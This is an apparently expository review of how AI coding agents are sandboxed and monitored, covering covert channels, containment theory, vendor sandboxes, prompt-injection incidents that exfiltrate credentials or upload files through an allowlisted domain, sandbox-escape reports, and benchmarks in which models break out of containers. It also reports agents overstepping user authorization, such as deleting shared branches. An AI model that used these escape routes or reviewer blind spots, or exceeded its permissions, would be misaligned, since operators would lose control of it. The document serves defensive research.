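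Millen first encountered covert channels at a meeting about an experimental security kernel. He had just proved that the kernel obeyed its security model, which restricted who could read and write what. The kernel's designer then explained how a program with access to secret data could signal to a less trusted one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model could not represent this kind of signal.

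Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact description of what it should do, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, which does only a few essential jobs and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Its developers announced in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of its C code correct, which is roughly what Anderson meant by "small enough".

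The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes for every possible input. This rules out whole classes of programming error, including many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in other kernels. Later proofs covered the compiled program on some processors and showed that a correctly configured seL4 keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. Testing could not establish these results, because it covers only the inputs somebody tries.

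The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let programs read memory across boundaries that the software had set up correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory also need separate control.
- **Unverified code.** The original proof took the kernel's startup code and a small amount of low-level code on trust.
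- **Timing.** The proofs about data flow cover what programs can store and read. They don't rule out messages sent through changes in speed.
- **Configuration.** The kernel enforces the permissions it receives. If an administrator gives the agent access to the login keys, a verified kernel will reliably provide it.
- **Permitted services.** The proof stops at the edge of the kernel, so it says nothing about what a proxy or package mirror does with a request it is allowed to receive.

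A verified kernel would be an excellent outer boundary for the coding agent. The agent would still need ordinary Linux tools, so the company would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. A flaw in that Linux system could give the agent control of everything inside its virtual machine, but not a way into other virtual machines.

### Can anyone decide whether a program is harmful?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containing a sufficiently intelligent machine is mathematically impossible. It considers a machine that could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would require simulating such a machine, and that this is infeasible in theory and in practice.

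Their argument builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. The argument shows that a perfect test for harm would provide such a procedure:

1. Suppose a test called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running the program would harm people.
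2. Take any program T that is harmless in itself, with any input.
3. Write a new program that runs T on that input and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
5. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a test that is right about every possible program, which is less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't depend on intelligence, since the harmful program in step 3 could be very simple. Engineers contain simple programs every day without deciding in general which ones are harmful.

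A designer can avoid the problem in several ways. One is to accept only programs that a checker can prove safe, which means rejecting many harmless ones. Another is to limit the running time. No method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. The designer can also remove output channels. A program with no network connection can't send data over the network, whatever it computes.

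Lampson had already given the main idea behind this reply when he wrote that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. A sandbox has to refuse an agent's request to read the login keys, but it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will make one.

The theorem still limits what can be achieved by scanning an agent's code before running it, because every scanner will miss some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones or fail to give an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues are also right that the same problem applies to whatever the designer lets out of the sandbox. A rule can block all outgoing messages without evaluating them, but letting only the harmless ones through requires determining which ones are harmless.

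### Questions, answers and the AI box

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman AI was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would also lead to their release.

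Bostrom later suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This is defense in depth, but because the oracles are similar, a common-cause failure could lead them all to give the same misleading answer.

Roman Yampolskiy connected this debate to computer security. His *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) defined an AI confinement problem modeled on Lampson's and proposed a protocol for safer confinement, which he expected to delay harm but did not present as a permanent solution. He later worked with James Babcock and János Kramár on the more practical question of how to test an advanced AI safely when its motives and abilities are unknown. They wrote that such a system might tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

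Tampering, copying and persuasion call for different defenses. Keeping the scoring program and its records outside the sandbox helps against tampering, and egress controls help against copying. Neither helps much against persuasion, which uses the channel people opened on purpose.

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from role-plays that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played a boxed AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. Yudkowsky reported that the gatekeeper let him out in the first two games and in one of three later games played for money. This evidence is weak because there were only five games, the gatekeepers were volunteers, the stakes were small compared with a real release, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody can check how he won. The games suggest that a confident gatekeeper can give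 in, but they don't show how often real operators would, or whether a machine would do better than Yudkowsky.

### The output people act on

A useful system must produce some output, and people will act on it. Lampson's masking rule works for a bill, which the customer can calculate in advance, but it fails for the system's answers because a customer who could determine those in advance would not need to ask.

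Limiting the capacity of the output also protects less than it seems to. An oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a day sends far less than the Defense Department's limit of one bit per second allows. But if the question is whether a new drug is safe, a single wrong bit could harm thousands of people. A capacity limit helps protect secrets because it restricts how much information leaves the box, but it doesn't limit the consequences of believing that information.

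Some outputs are safer because people can check them without trusting their source. If the sandbox may release only mathematical proofs, a small program can verify each step and reject an invalid proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. Most work has no such checker. When a coding agent repairs a failing test, the company can confirm that the test now passes, but to know that the new code does nothing else, it must meet Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement.

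That code leaves the sandbox by design, and the company then runs it on its own servers, perhaps with access to customers' data. Lampson's rule about untrusted programs applies there too, so the company has to confine those servers unless it has good reason to trust the code.

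## How deployed AI products are contained

Companies that sell AI agents can't confine them as strictly as Lampson's rules require, because customers want an agent to work on their files and then want to use the results. In May 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed public account of how a company handles this, covering three products built on its Claude models. Anthropic chose which failures to describe and took many of the figures from usage data that outsiders can't inspect. The failures it admits are probably the most reliable part, since a company has little reason to invent them.

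### Three products and their boundaries

The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary container with gVisor's user-space kernel between the code and the host. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so nobody has to approve its commands. The danger is mainly to Anthropic and its other customers, and most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and controlling access between internal services. The drawbacks are that users don't get a lasting workspace and the agent can't work directly on projects stored on their computers.

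Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine. At launch, it needed the user's approval for almost everything except reading files. Anthropic thought developers could judge these requests because they can read shell commands and already install packages from strangers several times a week. Anthropic later added a process sandbox that uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. The sandbox lets the agent work freely in the project folder but blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, these limits also apply to every program the agent starts. The developer only has to decide on requests to exceed the limits. The agent can still read files elsewhere on the disk, which may include login keys.

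Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent that finds login keys can send them out. Without file limits, it can change files in ways that let it escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Cowork is for office workers, who mostly can't tell whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment. The original version ran the whole agent in a VM on the user's computer. The user picks a folder to share with the VM and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A misbehaving agent could still ruin the contents of a writable folder. A full VM also takes time to start and loses some compatibility. For example, plug-ins that work with a database on the user's computer couldn't run inside the VM, so Anthropic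 moved local plug-ins onto the host.

Anthropic also moved the agent loop there so that a VM failure would not stop the whole product. Anthropic says that Cowork can keep using its file and web tools while the VM is down, and that only shell commands and other code have to wait.

By October 2026 Anthropic had changed the design again. New sessions run in the cloud by default, according to its *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, with the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers. All traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent can't reconfigure. Users on individual plans can't choose where a new task runs. Their tasks can now continue after they close their laptops, but any local file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers. A cloud session can still reach the user's computer by requesting files from connected folders through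 the desktop app.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Users approved about 93% of permission requests according to its May account, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This gap is a better sign of inattention than the approval rate alone, although a plan also gives users more to disagree with.

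Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allowed far more than they appeared to. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for signs that it is going off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

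In Anthropic's internal use, the number of requests developers saw fell by 84% after sandboxing. This figure measures how often developers were interrupted and doesn't show whether accidents became less common.

Anthropic later tested users' judgment directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

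The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its product needed fewer interruptions. But even if real developers caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions such as reading files and making edits inside the project folder go through without review. The reviewer judges most of the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad command. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which reduces the risk that the same malicious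 text will mislead both models.

Anthropic designed the reviewer mainly to catch overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorized. In one internal example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project), and the agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server.

The reviewer caught about 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed about nine of only 52 real overeager actions, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The 0.4% is more precise because it comes from 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm because the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user.

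A fast filter checks each command, and a slower step reconsiders only what the filter flags. The filter alone would have missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic added the slower step, accepting more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

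In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The figures Anthropic published also show how often the testers and auto mode missed the same ones:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only 6. Commands that the reviewer classified as safe apparently also tended to look safe to people, so asking an inattentive user to check again after auto mode would add very little protection.

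Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may account for part of the gap.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It compares auto mode with how people typically respond to permission requests, but someone who reads every command carefully may do better than auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

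### Data that left by permitted routes

Prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts but 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive ones. Repetition alone could explain the increase, because if each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can plant instructions in thousands of web pages or files.

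These rates also don't cover attacks that arrive through the user. In the internal exercise where Claude obeyed pasted instructions in 24 of 25 runs, an Anthropic researcher had sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with the prompt attached. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read login credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

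All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed in general. A file limit that kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the theft, as would a network limit that blocked the outside server.

In another case, an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through a domain on its allowlist. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the allowlist included them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, including the proxy, which allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

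This failure led Anthropic to treat an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that destination, which here included uploading files to a stranger's account. The proxy that checks for the session's own token narrowed this permission without changing the destination.

Willison noted in 2025 that OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, advises users to limit the permitted HTTP methods as well as the domains. A rule might let the agent download from a site but not upload to it. This reduces the risk of a data leak but does not remove it, because a download request can still carry some data out.

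The web version of Claude Code goes further for git, the system developers use to store and share versions of their code. According to Anthropic, a proxy outside the sandbox checks what the agent is sending and which branch it will change before adding the user's real credentials. For the coding agent that needs packages, a similar proxy could allow downloads of named packages and refuse everything else the registry offers, such as publishing new ones. But engineers have to write and maintain such rules for each service.

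### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to watch employees' computers for suspicious activity, but this software can't observe activity inside Cowork's VM. Anthropic says EDR software on a company's computers can't observe sessions moved to the cloud either.

In June 2026, neither Anthropic's audit logs nor the interface that companies use for compliance checks included Cowork activity. By October, the compliance interface covered it.

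Codex is easier to monitor because its local version runs as ordinary programs under the host's operating system. OpenAI (2026) reports that when EDR software flags unusual behavior by Codex, an AI system examines the agent's logs and passes its analysis to the company's security team. The logs record what the user asked for, what the agent did and which actions someone approved. Running Codex this way also makes isolation weaker, because a process sandbox relies on the host's kernel. The AI system that reads the logs needs limits too, since an attacker may have written some of the text in them.

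### Designs from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the cloud version of Codex installs packages without keeping the network open. During setup, the container can use the network and any passwords it needs. OpenAI then removes the passwords, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. This closes most routes out of the container before the agent starts. But packages can run code during installation, so a malicious one could act while the passwords and the network are both available. An offline agent also can't fetch another package if it needs one partway through its work.

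Like Claude Code, the local version of Codex runs in a process sandbox, has no network access by default and needs approval for actions outside that boundary. An automated reviewer can take over the approvals. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Web searches normally use an OpenAI-maintained index instead of live pages, which makes it harder for attackers to plant instructions.

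Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automated reviewer on. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so had an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI updated its reviewer before the results came out. The test also used substitute browser tools instead of either company's own, so the results reflect the models more than the complete products.

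Microsoft is building containment into Windows. Its Execution Containers, released as an early preview in June (Microsoft, 2026), let developers declare what an agent may do, and Windows enforces those limits with a choice of isolation levels. InfoQ (2026) cautions that the preview is not yet a complete security boundary.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* gives general advice rather than describing a particular product. It recommends that agents start with no permissions and have identities separate from their users'. It also recommends that ordinary code, not the model, determine when a person must review an action, because malicious text could cause a model to skip the review. Codex partly follows this advice. Its sandbox boundary determines which actions need approval, but a model may then approve them. Claude Code's auto mode has fixed rules about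 what to send for review, but a model makes most of the difficult decisions.

The evidence on Google's coding tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, comes from outside researchers. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes how the company Pillar Security tested both tools, along with Codex and a rival, Cursor. Typically, the agent wrote a file it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it, causing harm without the sandbox having to fail. For example, a settings file can contain commands that a code editor runs automatically.

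OpenAI and Cursor's developers fixed problems that Pillar reported. Google accepted two findings about Antigravity as valid but considered them hard to exploit and did not fix them. Pillar replied that an attacker needs only a developer who trusts a malicious project, which is an everyday risk with these tools. Codex now makes some sensitive folders inside a project read-only, including those that hold its own settings and git's records. That protects against some attacks, but an agent still has to be able to write code that the developer will eventually run.

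### Did the standard components hold?

Several outside reports support Anthropic's conclusion that standard isolation software is more dependable than what a company builds itself. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a flaw in Claude Code's own network filter that could let traffic reach a server outside the allowlist. The flaw was present from October 2025 until Anthropic fixed it in March 2026.

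SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports another failure in custom code. On Windows, a service that Anthropic wrote passes commands into Cowork's VM. Researchers at the security company Armadin found that it accepted instructions it should have checked, which let them take control inside the VM and remove its network limits. The hypervisor, a standard component, did not fail. Anthropic said this did not count as a security flaw because an attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. Such an attacker could do a lot of damage without Cowork, but the VM would also let them hide from EDR software.

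But standard components don't always suit an agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that OpenAI rejected three isolation tools built into Windows. The first was too narrow for an agent that may run any developer tool. The second gave the agent a separate desktop, away from the user's real project. The third would have made the project folder writable by other untrusted programs.

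OpenAI therefore combined several Windows features into its own sandbox. The first version tried to block network access by changing settings that many programs check before connecting, but programs could ignore them. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The next version runs the agent's commands under a separate user account and uses the Windows firewall to block that account's network access. This is much stronger but requires an administrator's permission to set up. OpenAI wrote the code that connects the agent to the firewall, which is a standard Windows component.

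The strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion came in July 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the Linux kernel inside Cowork's VM on a Mac to give the agent full control of the VM. Cowork had shared the Mac's files with the VM but let only the VM's administrator access them, so the agent could then read and change files far outside the folder the user had connected. Anthropic had said in its May account that only that folder and a settings folder on the host were visible inside the VM.

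The kernel failed first, though it is a standard component that many attackers have tested. Because of how Anthropic had chosen to share files, the agent could then leave the VM through a connection the product had opened, without breaking the hypervisor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and the move to cloud sessions avoided the problem for new tasks.

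The reports therefore support a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's. In these cases the hypervisors held, but the Linux kernel, which is also mature but far larger, did not. This fits better with Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyze than with a rule that favors older mechanisms. The comparison rests on only a few cases.

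## Tests of how strong sandboxes are

The flaws in Cowork, Codex and their rivals became known because someone happened to examine those products, so they don't show which kind of sandbox is strongest. In mid-2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov made a fairer comparison by putting five sandboxes for AI-written code through the same checks. They ran each one with its default settings on the same server, and also drew on source code and public records of flaws. They assumed a company that runs untrusted code on its own machines, so the comparison leaves out attacks by one customer on another, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and leaks through shared hardware.

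### Five products compared

Three of the products, e2b, arrakis and microsandbox, use microVMs. Each has a different engine, which is the software that does the isolating. Daytona uses ordinary containers, and gVisor uses its own user-space kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured attack surface by listing 14 operating-system features that attackers have exploited and checking how many a program in each sandbox could reach. They tested for leakage with 28 checks for details that identify the host, such as its total memory or disk serial numbers. They also examined whether an operator could stack standard Linux protections on top of the sandbox engine, how many flaws in the engine had become public in the two years to May 2026, and how quickly fixes reached users.

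| Product | Type (engine) | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Protections the operator can't add, of 6 tested | Public flaws (possible escapes) | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | Current |
| e2b, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current |
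| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | Current |

Daytona did worst on leakage, stacking and flaw history. Most of its leaks occur because it shares the host's kernel. Its stacking result comes mainly from its developers' decision to start every container in a privileged mode, which switches off several protections an operator might want.

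Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, because operators care about different things. On resistance to escape alone, gVisor was the only product that met their standard without reservations. This result goes against the traditional view that VMs are the stronger barrier. It depends partly on their last measure, fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find errors). Of the five engines, only gVisor had a public fuzzing operation that ran continuously. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automated checks only tested whether the programs still compiled. One of those programs covered the disk component in which an outside auditor later found a serious flaw.

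Engine developers usually have a fix ready by the time a flaw becomes public. For Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the fix came out on the day of the announcement, and gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws became public. Developers held back the announcements until the fixes were ready, so these dates don't show how long the fixes took. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found long delays in some of the products built on these engines, and their findings suggest that the type of isolation is a poor guide to how well a company maintains its sandbox. Arrakis stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 newer releases, which included fixes for two serious flaws. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation, received its fixes promptly if the operator installed it as the documentation recommends.

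### What these measures miss

Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attack any of the five products, so their figures measure sandbox strength only indirectly, and some of them conflict. During an ordinary data-analysis script, arrakis's isolating software made only eight kinds of system call to the host, the fewest of the five. But a program inside arrakis could reach 12 of the 14 risky features, the most of the five. The first count covers what the isolating software needs from the host in normal work, and the second covers what a hostile program could try to use. The second count also doesn't distinguish between kernels. In a microVM, a reachable feature normally belongs to the VM's own kernel, while in Daytona it belongs to the host's.

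The code that remains in a small attack surface can also have flaws. Firecracker has the tightest filter in the comparison, permitting 55 system calls to gVisor's 84, but both of Firecracker's recent flaws could help an attacker cross into the host. They were in code for tasks that Firecracker has to do itself, such as imitating hardware for the VM, so blocking access to more of the host's kernel would not have removed them.

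Flaw counts depend on how hard people have looked, so a product with a clean record could be the least examined one. Libkrun, microsandbox's engine, has no published flaws, but it has no public fuzzing program, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it. They therefore left it out of the ranking on flaw history and called microsandbox's remaining risk unmeasured.

The stacking results have a different weakness. For most of the protections that a product does not apply by default, Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred from the source code that an operator could add them, but did not add them and check that the sandbox still ran. They expect some microVMs would stop working under at least one of these protections.

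### Costs, and defenses that nobody compares

Researchers usually test their own designs, with their own attacks and tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that designers of isolation systems and permission systems almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. One design, IsolateGPT, separates an agent's third-party apps and makes them communicate through controlled interfaces. It added less than 30% to the running time of most tested queries. Another, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so an operator can return an agent to an earlier state within milliseconds. Because the tasks and protections differ, a company can't use these figures to determine which design gives more security relative to its overhead.

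The Open Agent Passport system checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. A strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. This result assumes that the checking software remains intact, but a determined attacker would target that software.

The review also describes a test of barriers already in use. ShellSieve's developers collected 1,709 command blocklists from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and ran the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. This strongly supports Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for denying access by default. Rashidi adds that none of the isolation papers repeats its own tests against an attacker who searches for bypasses in this way.

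Hacking contests provide some independent evidence. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, where researchers win money for demonstrating unknown flaws, added a category for coding agents. Its rules excluded tricks that only changed what a model wrote and attacks that needed the agent's safety settings switched off. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although Anthropic and OpenAI already knew of some of them. The Codex flaw earned $40,000. Across all categories, the contest paid about $1.3 million for 47 flaws, or roughly $28,000 each. These prizes suggest that a flaw in a coding agent may cost far less than the value of the work it could expose, though prizes aren't market prices.

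### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

A company that assembles its own sandbox needs a way to compare the parts. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scoring scheme published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, limits on the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder.

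| Score | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An open network connection |
| 1 | The contained program's own cooperation | A proxy setting that programs can ignore |
| 2 | Software the program can't bypass from inside, though an operator can change its settings | A proxy that is the only way out |
| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once it applies | A filter on system calls |
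| 4 | The absence of the resource from the sandbox | No network device, or passwords kept outside |

OpenAI's first attempt to block Codex's network access on Windows, which relied on settings that programs could ignore, would score 1. Each layer gets a separate score from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it.

The scheme also counts a sandbox as protected against data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The taxonomy's author says the most common arrangement, a strong VM with an open network and unprotected credentials, gives a false sense of security. It could score 4 for separation from the host but 0 for both network and credentials. A VM with an allowlist would also fail the test if the coding agent's company left the login keys inside it.

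None of the 26 products scored so far covers all seven layers, so the scheme advises stacking products and taking the highest score in each layer. This step needs care, because two products that each score 3 may depend on the same kernel. The scores also only rank strength, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as strong as a 2. And because they rate the kind of enforcement, a product can score well even if the code behind it has a flaw.

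TechRadar criticizes the scheme for leaving out what happens after containment fails, such as how to stop an agent or replace stolen passwords. The scheme also scores whether logs exist but not how fast a warning reaches a person. The scheme's developers inferred most of the published scores from documentation, though they provide a program that tests a real sandbox. TechRadar's author tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but could not score most of it. OpenAI had described the environment as "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism.

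### Airlock

Most sandboxes rely on the host to keep the agent apart from the program that supervises it. If the agent takes over the host, it can change the supervisor's rules and logs. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose running the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. The processor and its firmware isolate these VMs from each other and prevent the host from reading or altering their memory.

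The agent's VM has only two connections to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's VM. When the agent opens a network connection, a small program forwards the request to the supervisor, which compares it with the user's policy. If the policy allows it, the supervisor makes the connection itself. The agent holds only fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations. An agent that gained full control of its own VM would still face these checks and have no real passwords to steal. This meets the requirement that an enforcing component be outside the agent's control.

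The supervisor also records the agent's file and network activity in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until its record is in the ledger. If an attacker later took over the supervisor's VM too, the records of earlier connections would survive, and only the last few seconds of other activity records could be lost.

Abdollahi and colleagues built a working prototype of Airlock for Arm processors, using OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under a policy. No commercial chip had the necessary Arm features, so they tested the prototype's functions in a simulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing hardware in software. They expect Airlock to run faster on real chips, but nobody has measured that.

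They timed 12 agent tasks six times in each configuration:

| Configuration | Mean task time | Time on local work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenShell in one VM | 85.7 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds | Not given |

Airlock made local work 33% slower but whole tasks only 7% slower, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The ledger raises the slowdown for whole tasks to about 11%, because each new encrypted connection waits about a quarter of a second for its record and a task opens about 15 connections. The slowdown would be larger for an agent that moves large amounts of data, since the link between the two VMs carried 51–70% less data per second than a link inside one VM. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, but writes that had to reach the disk before the agent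 could continue took 2.5 times as long.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed, but they don't report an attempt to break it, and they did not check whether the agents' answers were correct. They argue from the design that Airlock would contain a hostile agent, assuming that the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's whole VM, including its Linux kernel, work properly. Airlock also adds more than 9,000 lines of code to the trusted components, which is more than the entire seL4 kernel. Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that attackers would look first at new code of this kind.

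Airlock does not guarantee protection against misuse of permitted services. If the policy allowed a service where an attacker also had an account, the supervisor might let the agent upload files there, as Cowork's proxy did. Airlock also reduces covert channels but does not close all of them.

### Tests with a model inside

A more direct test puts a capable model in a sandbox and asks it to get out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute built with a researcher at the University of Oxford. In each of its 18 scenarios, the model works in a container inside a VM and succeeds if it reads a particular file in the VM. A model that escapes the container is still inside the VM.

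The researchers put a known weakness into every scenario, either a configuration mistake or a flaw that developers have since fixed. The scores therefore show whether a model can find and use that weakness, not how likely it is to escape from a well-configured, fully patched container. The test also has no monitoring, which makes it easier than many real settings.

In the first round of tests, the largest models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes that an expert could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs on medium-difficulty scenarios, and no model solved the hardest ones. Many runs cost about $1. Two months after the results came out, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. The newer models could use 40 times as much text per run, which may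 explain part of the improvement.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 individual runs, and the sandbox crashed in all of them. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape because it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. The test may therefore understate the model's ability.

Scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and it often wrote that it would need authorization. A low score can therefore reflect the model's reluctance, which isn't evidence of a strong sandbox.

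The researchers conclude that companies should not rely on an ordinary Docker container alone. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to limit access further.

SandboxEscapeBench can't show how well the outer VM would hold, because Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks on the hypervisor. During development, however, models found four unplanned escape routes, two of which relied on a configuration mistake in the VM. Later evidence from 2026 includes agents, cited by Abdollahi and colleagues, that escaped from VMs through configuration mistakes and programming errors. The engine comparison also lists three flaws from 2026 in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor that could help an attacker reach the host. These cases weaken any claim that a VM will certainly hold, but they don't provide a success rate to compare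 with the one for containers, so they give no reason to prefer a container to a VM.

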